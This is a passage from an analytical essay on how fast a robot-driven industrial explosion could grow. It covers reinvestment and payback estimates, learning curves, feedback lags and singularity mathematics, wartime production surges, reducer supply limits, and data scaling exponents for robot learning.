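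All of this assumes full automation, but Binder argues that production could keep growing for some time even if people still had to do a few tasks. Suppose production consists of 20 tasks that need equal amounts of labour, and robots learn 19 of them. The workers from those 19 can move to the last one, which then has 20 times as many people, so production can grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, before it runs short of labour. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, production could grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings.

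The arithmetic is right, but the result holds only if workers can switch tasks. A warehouse worker cannot quickly become a specialist in calibrating chip-making equipment. If only a thousand people can do the last unautomated task, they limit production almost at once, and the limit remains until somebody automates that task. In the economists Jones and Tonetti's model of such "weak links", every task is essential, and total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Binder replies that AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. That may well be true, but the input-output tables provide no evidence either way.

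Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected more broadly that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is correct, and Binder more or less accepts it. He writes that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology. The calculation does refute the common argument that factories and mines could not physically expand so fast. It cannot be used to judge how probable full automation is, or whether governments would permit the expansion.

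### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, in the Forethought report on the industrial explosion, estimate the initial speed in two simpler ways. They compare the value that factories add each year with the value of the factories' capital, and they estimate how quickly a robot pays for itself. They give the result as about a year in one place and as a few years in another.

The first estimate uses US manufacturing in 2022. The report gives value added as $2.6bn and capital as $5.4bn, but both must be in trillions. Opportimes (2026), citing the Commerce Department, gives value added of $2,650 billion for that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $579 billion in fixed assets for hotels and other accommodation alone, about a hundred times the report's figure for all manufacturing capital. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which uses only the ratio of the two numbers.

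Factories therefore add value equal to their own capital in about two years. If they reinvest continuously, the new factories help too and capital doubles in 17 months. Some corrections shorten this and others lengthen it. The table applies three of them in turn, with round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Assumption | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories reinvest all value added | 0.48 | 17 months |
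| 8% of the capital wears out each year | 0.40 | 21 months |
| Longer hours raise output by 40% | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Factories need as much capital again in mines, power stations and roads | 0.26 | 2.7 years |

Both of the report's answers, about a year and a few years, are therefore reasonable, depending on how much supporting capital one counts. Binder's tables count this capital properly, which is a good reason to prefer them. They also separate factories that make machine tools from factories that make goods such as breakfast cereal.

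Before correction, the estimate based on robot payback implies much faster growth. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. It earns about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If the owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number would double in about four weeks.

This is far too fast for an economy, for two reasons. First, robots can earn a human wage only while they are scarce. If competition between them cut the price of their work to $3 an hour, payback would take 14 months. Second, robots need buildings and machinery to work with. If these cost $400,000 per robot, payback would take 20 months even at the full wage, and the robots, buildings and machinery together would double in about 14 months. Payback time is therefore a poor guide to how fast robots can reproduce, though it is a good guide to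 how eagerly companies will buy the first ones.

### How soon growth would speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect reproduction to speed up because manufacturers learn from experience. On a *learning curve*, each doubling of the number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage. Most of their hardware examples need between 1 and 2.5 doublings of production to halve the cost, although computer chips need only about 0.2. Halving the cost doubles the growth rate, so they judge from such evidence that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

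This rule implies a blow-up date. Let k be the number of fleet doublings that it takes to double the growth rate, and g the growth rate at the start. The growth rate is then g·(R/R₀)^(1/k), where R₀ is the initial fleet. Kendiukhov's formula covers this kind of growth, with n = 1 + 1/k, so the time left until the blow-up is

T = k/g

For a fleet that doubles once a year (g = 0.69), T is 1.4 years if k is 1 and 7.2 years if k is 5. With Binder's growth rate of 0.59, which accounts for construction delays, T is 1.7 years if k is 1 and 8.5 years if k is 5.

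The data loop in the preceding section follows the same formula, with k = (1+η)/η, where η is the data returns exponent. For k to be 5, η would have to be 0.25. No value of η gives k = 1, so reaching the fast end of the range requires falling costs as well as better-trained robots.

The learning curve must also apply to factories, power stations and machine tools, so that builders learn to produce them with half the work. Cheaper robots alone would hardly speed up the economy in Binder's tables, where even free robots add only 8% to the growth rate. The reproduction rate of US industry has fallen since 1947, which is not encouraging, although manufacturers in those decades were trying to save labour and had no reason to maximize how fast industry could reproduce itself.

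AI might learn more from each robot built than human engineers do. If it learned ten times as much, costs would fall to any given level after a tenth as much production. The acceleration would then start sooner, but k would change only if the AI also made the curve steeper.

### Limits from energy and biology

Energy limits how short the doubling time can become. A solar panel that takes a year to produce the energy used to make it cannot support a growth rate above 1.0 a year, or a doubling time shorter than about eight months. Most of the material in a present-day panel makes it last for decades, which is wasteful in an economy that will soon be many times larger. In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates that thin panels designed to last one year, with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, would have an energy payback time of about ten days. With factories and delays included,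 energy production could double in about 16 days. He is less sure about robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

Some living things reproduce even faster. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours, so physics permits such fast reproduction, but they are microscopic and cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Small size may itself help. A reader of the third part, who had made a cruder calculation for a self-reproducing machine shop, estimated that the shop would double in about five weeks if everything in it were five times smaller. The reader acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not speed up in the same way.

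Whether a fleet could approach the 16-day limit depends on k. Suppose it starts with a million robots and a doubling time of one year. To reach 16 days, its growth rate has to rise 23-fold. If k is 1, the fleet must also grow 23-fold, to 23 million robots. If k is 5, it must grow about six million-fold, to six trillion robots. At one kilowatt each, which is Binder's assumption, the robots alone would use about as much power as solar panels on all the world's land could supply, and factories would need more. At the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, the fleet would surely run out of energy or space long before it approached the limit.

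### Production under human management

People will run the factories for the next few years. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that the engineers and managers are ordinary humans, and they leave out robots that build robots.

They look first at earlier surges in demand, most of them in wartime. The figures show how many times larger production became each year, before and after the surge:

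| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

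Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they consider most comparable. Applying it to current trends gives production doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for established types such as drones. They aren't sure whether wartime is an optimistic comparison. Governments could order car factories to make tanks, but a robot that replaces manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did.

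They then check which parts would run out. The world makes enough cameras, batteries and bearings for a hundred times as many robots. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid in their analysis needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the output in 2025, if no other industry gets any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers.

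This ceiling can rise, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chip production. Denain and Rivière expect at least a fourfold increase by 2030 under existing plans, which they say would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Reaching 3 million from the current 500,000 would take a sixfold increase. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges.

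If the surge comes at the end of 2027, much of 2028 goes into building factories. For the end of 2030, they give these yearly rates of humanoid production:

| Humanoids per year | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

In their scenario, production stands at about 200,000 a year when the surge begins. Reaching 5 to 10 million three years later would require production to double every six to eight months, faster than in Binder's fully automated economy, even though people are still doing the work. Both results can hold because a young robot industry can draw steel, machine tools and electricians from a far larger economy, just as the invented economy with ten robots per factory could multiply its robots while its factories hardly grew. Once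 robot makers need a large share of the world's machinery, they can expand only as fast as the industries that supply them.

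## Time lags around the loop

A new factory makes no robots until it is built, even if the robot industry can easily draw on its suppliers. The equations that produce a blow-up leave out such delays. In them, a robot's work instantly adds to the fleet, and its experience instantly improves the software. Ord argues that a singularity becomes much harder to reach once a model includes the time each turn of the loop takes. He is writing about AI that improves AI, but the mathematics applies to any feedback loop.

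### Growth in steps

Suppose x grows according to dx/dt = x², starting from x = 1, with time in years. By the integral test, x reaches infinity after exactly one year.

If the improvement arrives once a year, so that each step adds x² to x, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The number of digits roughly doubles with each step after that, but x is finite in every year. It would still be finite under a steeper rule, because only finitely many steps come before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

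In continuous equations, only a narrow range of rules for the growth rate, such as A·log(A), makes A grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time. With time steps of fixed length, A grows this way whenever the increase per step rises more than proportionally with A. Ord therefore regards such growth as the default.

Most feedback loops run in steps, although the steps may be too short to notice. In Ord's example, a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, and the feedback howl gets louder in jumps a tenth of a second apart. A continuous equation describes that well enough, but it is much worse at describing an industry whose factories take a year to build.

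### When infinitely many steps fit into a finite time

The steps need not all take equally long. Ord lets the *n*th turn of the loop take a generation time Tₙ and add an amount ΔAₙ to capability. His theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

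The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many turns finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A never passes a certain level. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish by a fixed date and carry A past every level.

Both conditions must hold. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., their sum grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if the *n*th turn adds only 1/n. A singularity therefore results mostly from the shrinking of the generation time.

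Suppose each generation of factories doubles the robot fleet, the first generation takes a year to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The fleet would then become infinite after two years. But if building a factory always takes at least three months, the generations take 12, 6, 3, 3, 3… months. These times add up to infinity, so the fleet stays finite at every date. It grows eightfold in the first 21 months and then doubles every three months until some resource runs out.

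A minimum generation time keeps this growth exponential only if each turn also multiplies the fleet by no more than some fixed factor. Without that limit growth can still accelerate, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, where the factor rises from 2 to 3 to 7. Ord thinks the combination of the two limits is quite plausible for AI research. He describes accelerating growth while the generation time falls to its minimum, then a fast exponential, then a plateau. The combination seems at least as plausible for factories, since even very clever robots can raise a production line's output only so far.

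### Generation time and doubling time

The doubling time depends on both how long each turn of the loop takes and how much it adds, so it can change even when the generation time doesn't. In the yearly steps above, the generation time is always 12 months, but the doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2. It keeps falling towards zero without producing a singularity.

Nuclear reactors show the opposite case. *Why AI may not foom* discusses Enrico Fermi's uranium pile, which had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, meaning that each fission caused 1.0006 more on average. Neutron generations follow one another very quickly, but the activity takes about 1,150 generations to double.

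Doubling time and generation time have also differed in robotics. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, although a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build. Production could double faster than a factory could be built because the industry was tiny and each expansion could be many times larger than the last. The production figures are therefore a poor guide to the generation time.

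### Lags of different lengths

In practice, the lags in a loop vary, with some data reaching the engineers within minutes and some after a year. *Delay equations* model these lags by letting today's growth depend on earlier values of x. If the lag is always exactly one year, x cannot become infinite in finite time, because its growth in any year depends only on its values from the year before, which were finite.

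Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, studies growth that depends on a weighted average of the whole past, with weights that fade exponentially. An integral test again decides between blow-up and growth that stays finite. With the rule used here, the growth of x equals the square of this average, and x blows up however long the average lag is. The table compares four versions of the rule, each with x = 1 up to the start:

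| How x feeds back into its own growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a lag | infinite | – | – | – |
| With lags that average one year, some of them close to zero | 2.3 | 7.4 | about 120 | infinite since year 3.5 |
| With a lag of exactly one year | 2 | 4.3 | 13 | 78 |
| In yearly steps | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 |

The second and third rows have the same average lag, but growth blows up in only one of them. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the shortest lag, which is easy to get wrong. Exponentially fading weights are popular because they are mathematically convenient, but they bring back the singularity that the lag should have removed.

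Győri, Nakata and Röst (2017), in *Unbounded and blow-up solutions for a delay logistic equation with positive feedback*, found a similar trap. In their equation, the percentage growth rate of a population x is r·(1 + α·x(t) − x(t−1)). The α term boosts growth at once, and the last term restrains it after a lag. For any α above zero, some starting histories make x grow to infinity in finite time. With r = 1 and α = 0.1, the restraint is ten times as strong as the boost, and small disturbances die away. But if x jumps from 1 to 20, it reaches infinity half a lag later, before the restraint has responded to the jump.

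A model of robot fleets could easily combine instant growth with a delayed restraint, such as a power shortage or a new law. The resulting singularity would be an artefact, because no part of the robot loop is instantaneous.

### The lags in order

*Building a factory* is the longest step in the loop. Denain and Rivière estimate that it takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

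Tesla's conversion of a car line in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid may have been faster. 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives about four months for the conversion. That must be partly a forecast, because the last cars left the line in early May and the report appeared on 2 July. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026), crews removed the old line in 46 days and Tesla planned small-scale production for late July or August.

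*Making and installing robots* adds more months, because a finished factory does not start at full speed. Figure's line took almost four months to reach one robot an hour. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, warned that early Optimus output would be very slow because the robot has about 10,000 unique parts and everything about making it is new. Shipping and installation then take additional time.

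*Gathering experience* can be quick if the robots already have a good general model. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how long robots took to reach 80% success at restocking grocery shelves. One robot needed 174 minutes, two needed 127 and four needed 72. A larger fleet therefore shortens this lag. If the trend continued, 1,000 robots would need about two minutes, at which point the time a single attempt takes would limit further gains.

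Retraining used to mean collecting a batch of data, training for days and sending out a new model. Pan and colleagues train continuously while the robots work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Learning while Deploying*. They ran 16 robots for four hours, collecting about 60 robot-hours of new data, and the average score on eight tasks rose from 88% to 95%.

*Testing* comes before redeployment in any careful company, and it may become the slowest part of the software loop. Pan and colleagues tested laundry folding with 50 attempts of up to 500 seconds each. That takes one robot up to seven hours, compared with only three hours for training.

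More reliable robots take longer to test. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At five minutes per attempt, that is 250 robot-hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts takes 25,000 robot-hours, which would occupy a fleet of 16 for two months. A company with thousands of robots could finish in a day if it were willing to run unproven software on all of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their training method does not explicitly model safety.

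Redeploying software takes almost no time. In a longer run of the same system, data from a finished attempt typically reached the training computers in 41 seconds, and a new model reached the robots in 38 seconds.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

The software loop has a minimum lag of minutes or days, and the hardware loop has one of months. In the nine months a fast Chinese builder needs to build a factory, a company could complete about 1,600 consecutive four-hour training runs, or 39 if each new model also needed a week of testing. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* draws the same contrast for AI, where training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

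Going around the fast loop many times therefore achieves less than one might expect. Until new robots arrive, the fleet adds data at a roughly steady rate. If its data grow tenfold in that time and the data returns exponent η is 0.2, each robot becomes 58% more productive, whether the company retrains every hour or every month. Frequent retraining mainly makes the gain come sooner.

The fast loop also changes only part of the system. While their robots were working, Wang and colleagues updated the part of the model that produces movements, but not the part that handles vision and language. Pan and colleagues found that models with more initial training still finished ahead after practice. Ord expects a similar limit on very short loops in AI research. An AI agent could rewrite the software around itself every few seconds, but would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model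 stayed the same.

Investors can shorten the slow loop by funding new factories before the loop completes. Tesla was already planning a larger factory in Texas for the summer of 2027 before its Fremont line had started production. Demand-led growth can run ahead of the robots' abilities in this way for as long as investors remain confident, but self-reproducing growth cannot, because it relies on existing robots to build the new factories.

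### Fast growth without a singularity

Growth can still be far too fast for comfort without a singularity, as Ord himself points out. If AI merely made AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's progress, but the shape of the curve would not change. The robot fleet that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, so 1,000 robots become about four million in three years and about a billion in five. If a government took two years to pass a law, the fleet would grow 256-fold in that time.

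The reply is right that the absence of a singularity is no reassurance. But the lags still matter a great deal, because they largely determine how fast the growth is. Suppose that robots do all the work of building robots and never wear out, and that each new robot starts work a time L after the work that went into it. The growth rate g is then the solution of g = s·e^(−gL), where s is what the growth rate would be without a lag. This gives the following doubling times:

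| Robots' productivity at building robots | No lag | Nine-month lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 10 times as high | 1.2 months | 4.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 100 times as high | 4 days | 2.2 months | 4.6 months |

Making robots 100 times as productive makes the fleet grow 100 times as fast if there is no lag, but only about five times as fast if the lag is two years. At that higher productivity, shortening the lag from two years to nine months speeds up growth about as much as another tenfold rise in productivity.

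Ignoring the lags can also make a forecast's dates far too early. With no lag, the self-reproducing fleet with η = 0.2 and an initial doubling time of one year reached infinity after 8.7 years. By then, the same fleet would have grown roughly 200-fold with a nine-month lag and roughly 30-fold with a two-year lag. Both lagged fleets would still be accelerating.

Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. For robots, part of this information would be hard to hide, because large factories take many people to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one of Tesla's largest factories requires 2,000 workers.

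## How robot performance improves with more data

The fleet equations need a value for the data returns exponent η, and the values used so far were invented. Robotics researchers usually measure errors and rarely measure useful output per robot. Errors often fall in a regular way as training data grows, and the error exponent β describes how fast. β is probably the best available evidence about η, although the two can differ by a factor of ten.

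### Fitting a scaling law

To fit a *scaling law*, researchers train the same model on larger and larger parts of a dataset, test each version in the same way, and look for a formula that links the error to the amount of data D. The usual choice is a power law:

error = (c/D)^β

Here c is a constant. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a falling straight line whose steepness is β. Suppose a robot fails in 40% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations (recordings of a person steering it through the task) and in 20% after 10,000. Then β is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30.

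Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, so small differences in β matter a great deal:

| β | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as much | 10 billion times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

The last column applies to a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and must reach 99% before people will let it work unsupervised.

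Many researchers add a constant, E, to the formula to represent error that no amount of data would remove. For example, a robot may still make errors because its camera images are too blurry to show exactly where a hole is. The power law then applies only to the part of the error above E.

### Prediction error and working robots

The easiest error to measure is *prediction error*, the difference between the movements a model predicts and those a person made in recordings kept out of training. Measuring it doesn't require running a robot, so researchers can test hundreds of models this way.

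Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The company trained models on up to 270,000 hours of manual work recorded in homes, warehouses and workplaces, then trained them further on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error fell as a power law in the number of recordings, but the paper does not give the exponent. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. In blind tests on real robots, success rates also rose with the amount of initial training data. Some reached 99%, but the best models had also trained on more than 550 hours of data for those tasks.

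*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports the same trend over a smaller range. Prediction error fell as the training set grew from about 2,500 hours to about 20,000, and the amount of data mattered more than model size. In *EgoScale* (2026), which used 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people, the error fell by about the same amount with every doubling of the data, whereas a power law would have it fall by the same percentage each time. This formula fits the results almost perfectly, but it eventually predicts an error below zero, so it must fail somewhere beyond the range tested.

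The robot maker Astribot used a formula that discounts repetition. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), its researchers replace D in the power law with

D = U + U·n*·(1 − e^(−n/n*))

where U is the amount of unique data, n is the number of times the model sees them again, and n* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If n* is 5, five repeats are worth about 3.2 fresh datasets of the same size, and endless repetition is worth no more than five. This is one way to calculate effective data. The formula predicted the error closely, but the curves show more and more passes over one dataset, whose size stayed the same. They support the discount for repetition and are weak evidence about β, for which the text gives no value.

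A model with a low prediction error can still fail on a real robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four widely used models, one of them in two versions, on 12 to 200 demonstrations each. Cowling then compared their prediction errors with their success in 930 attempts to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using a cheap robot arm. For each model, both prediction errors and failures fell as the number of demonstrations increased. Across models, however, the ranking by prediction error was almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by success, and the model with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

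In 96% of those attempts, the arm never left its starting position. In the demonstrations, the operator paused for about three seconds before moving, and the model had apparently learned to wait. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, the success rate rose from 5% to 49%, an improvement no one could have expected from the prediction errors. The recordings always show a person doing the task, so a test based on them cannot detect a robot that fails to start.

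This was one task on one arm, and the results from Generalist AI and *EgoScale* suggest that prediction error can be a good guide to performance within a single well-tuned system, but it is not reliable for comparing systems. *Physical AI* likewise finds no dependable link yet between prediction error and success on a working robot.

### Success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The main collection of exponents for task success, Sartor and Thompson's *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), is now mostly of historical interest. Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers, most from 2023 and 2024, and fitted a separate curve to each experiment that varied the amount of data. Across 131 experiments, the exponent β had a mean of 0.28 and a median of 0.22.

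Failure rates fell much faster with more data on tasks the robot had trained on. The average exponent was 0.39 for familiar tasks, where halving the failure rate took about 6 times as much data, and 0.16 for unfamiliar tasks, where it took nearly 90 times as much. The exponent for unfamiliar tasks matters most for a fleet meant to expand into new kinds of work.

These averages are probably too optimistic. Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes any experiment in which more data made the robot worse. Their formula has three adjustable numbers, including the constant E, and some experiments have only three data points. Such a formula can usually fit three points exactly, whether or not it is right. The typical experiment also covered only a tenfold range of data.

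They conclude that robots improve faster with data than language models do, but the comparison doesn't show much because their exponent is for failed tasks, while the language-model exponent of about 0.08 is for prediction error.

Robots have since trained on far more data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on real robots kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out slow improvement, since a power law with β = 0.1 also has no plateau.

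### A worked example from AgiBot

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has published a dataset of a million demonstrations. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on parts of it and tested how well a real robot then learned to wipe a table, fold shorts, pour water and make a sandwich. Each model made 120 attempts, some of them with new objects or visual distractions. The score is 1 if the robot completes every step, with partial credit for partial success.

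| Demonstrations | Score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 250,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Ten times as much data reduced the gap from 0.53 to 0.42, so β is log(0.53/0.42) / log 10, or about 0.10. Halving the remaining gap would then take about a thousand times as much data, or a billion demonstrations. A thousand robots that each recorded 100 demonstrations a day would need 27 years to collect that many.

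The paper's own fit is even less favourable. It puts the gap at 1.24·D^(−0.08), so halving the gap takes about 5,800 times as much data. That multiple is sensitive to rounding of the exponent, since 0.075 would give 10,300 and 0.085 would give 3,500. The exponent is lower than the three scores above imply because the fit includes a fourth point, for a model that skipped this first stage of training and scored 0.28. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so Shi and colleagues plotted that model at the number of demonstrations it saw in the second stage, which seems to have flattened the line.

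The measurement error is larger than the difference between the two fits. The score of a model trained on a tenth of the data has a standard error of 0.04. If the other scores are equally uncertain, a change of one standard error in either direction gives a β between about 0.05 and 0.15. Halving the gap would take about a million times as much data at the low end of that range and about a hundred times as much at the high end.

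If the formula includes an irreducible error E, it fits the same three scores exactly with β = 0.53 and E = 0.37. The exponent is five times as high as without E, but the forecast is much worse, because the gap could never fall below 0.37 and so could not be halved. Three points are too few to show whether such a floor exists. Exponents fitted with a floor, like Sartor and Thompson's, are therefore not comparable with exponents fitted without one.

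Shi and colleagues also found ways to raise the score without collecting more data. When they used only a tenth of the dataset, a sample from all the tasks gave a score of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the tasks most similar to the test and 0.33 for a sample from only a few scenes. If β is 0.1, raising the score from 0.36 to 0.46 just by adding data would take more than five times as much. Correcting for the different speeds at which people had made the demonstrations raised the score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain that 2.5 times as much data had given.

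### Tight tolerances

Exponents also depend on how precise the task must be. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole, stack blocks and roll a ball to a target, and varied the tolerance of each task. They tested each model in 300 trials. Failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but β was much lower when the tolerance was tight. For the peg, β fell from 0.72 to 0.19 as the clearance shrank from 10 mm to 4 mm. For the blocks, it fell from 0.26 to 0.06 as the tolerance tightened. At a β of 0.06, halving the failures takes about 100,000 times as much data.

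They combine these results into a second law, for the number of demonstrations N that a given success rate requires at tolerance P:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the success rate, and c is the tightest tolerance the system can ever reach. As P approaches c, the right-hand side goes to infinity. For the peg, c is 2.35 mm. The last column below applies the law with logarithms to base 2, since the constants of the two laws agree only on that reading:

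| Clearance | β | Data needed to halve failures | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as much | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 29 million |

The largest of these numbers should not be taken literally, because Xu and colleagues extrapolated from training sets of sizes such as 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, with only one training run for each point. They also averaged the three best test results from each run, which overstates the robots' performance, and did all the training and testing in simulation.

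The limit c depends on the equipment and the quality of the demonstrations as well as on the task. Without the robot's wrist camera, c rose from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. It fell to 1.27 mm when the demonstrations came from a program that pushed the peg straight in without first making small corrections. That program missed about half the time at a clearance of 5 mm, while the program that made corrections almost always succeeded. But Xu and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, and the direct movements were easier to imitate.

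If real robots behave similarly, data will help least with the precise assembly that robot factories need. But this may not limit the manufacturing loop much, because factories have long achieved such precision with conventionally programmed machines, which need no demonstrations.

### When the method changes too

In April 2026, five months after GEN-0, Generalist AI announced GEN-1. The average success rate on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones) was 19% for a model without prior training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the training data grew from 270,000 hours to over half a million. Failures fell from 36% to 1% with not quite twice as much data, which would imply a β of nearly 6 if the extra data were the only cause. The same calculation gives a β of 24 for Chef Robotics' burger robot.

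Neither number is reliable, because Generalist AI also used more computing power, improved its training methods, let the robots learn by trial and error, and changed how the model runs on the robot. The company acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%. GEN-1 is strong evidence that robots are improving quickly, but it doesn't provide an exponent for data. It also isn't evidence for a fleet data loop, because its initial training used recordings of people with wearable devices and no robot data.

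Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes the company's next model after GEN-1. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, the model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Its prediction error fell throughout more than eight months of training, but the engineers also changed the architecture and algorithms during that time, so more data may not be the only cause. GEN-1 had a higher success rate but was tested on different tasks, so the 83% does not mean that performance fell.

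Even with the same data, a different method can give a different exponent. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compares three ways of learning from human video before training on a fixed set of robot data. The table gives average success over three real-robot tasks with 20 attempts each. The last column is calculated from the results at 1,000 and 5,000 hours:

| What the model learns from the video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours | β |
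|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand movements | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% | −0.05 |
| Actions inferred by an earlier method | 55% | 62% | 75% | 77% | 0.31 |
| Actions inferred by the paper's method | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% | 0.56 |

The first row also shows how erratic such results can be. On one of the three tasks, which involved a cup, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% and then fell to 40% as the amount of video increased. The results up to 3,000 hours, taken alone, would have looked like a scaling law.

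Performance also depends on model size. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), enlarging the model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters raised success on one set of simulated tasks from 39% to 77%, with five demonstrations per task for both models. At β = 0.2, achieving the same reduction in failures with more data alone would take about 140 times as many demonstrations. A scaling law may not appear if the model is too small. Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between data and success in their ball-rolling task until they enlarged the network, after which the results followed a clear power law.

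Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which describes the training and testing of the ball-picking arm, shows how misleading an estimate of β can be when it covers a short range of dataset sizes. One model, trained from scratch, went from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100, which implies a β of 1.2. A large pretrained model started much higher but stayed near 70% from 25 demonstrations onwards, which implies a β of about zero. Neither figure is strong evidence about robots in general. All versions of a model trained for the same number of steps, so training used each image about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12, and the plateau may only mean that the model needed longer training. The tests were also noisy, since repeating a ten-attempt test on the same model changed the result by two successes on average.

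### A range for β

The success-based exponents are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Task | Range of data | Attempts per model | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson | Various, familiar | About tenfold | Varies | 0.39 |
| Sartor and Thompson | Various, unfamiliar | About tenfold | Varies | 0.16 |
| Shi and colleagues | Four household tasks | Tenfold | 120 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Xu and colleagues | Peg in hole, simulated | About tenfold | 300 | 0.19–0.72 |
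| *LAPT-Scale* | Three tabletop tasks | Fivefold | 60 | −0.05 to 0.56 |
| Cowling | One ball, one basket | Eightfold | 40 | 1.2 |

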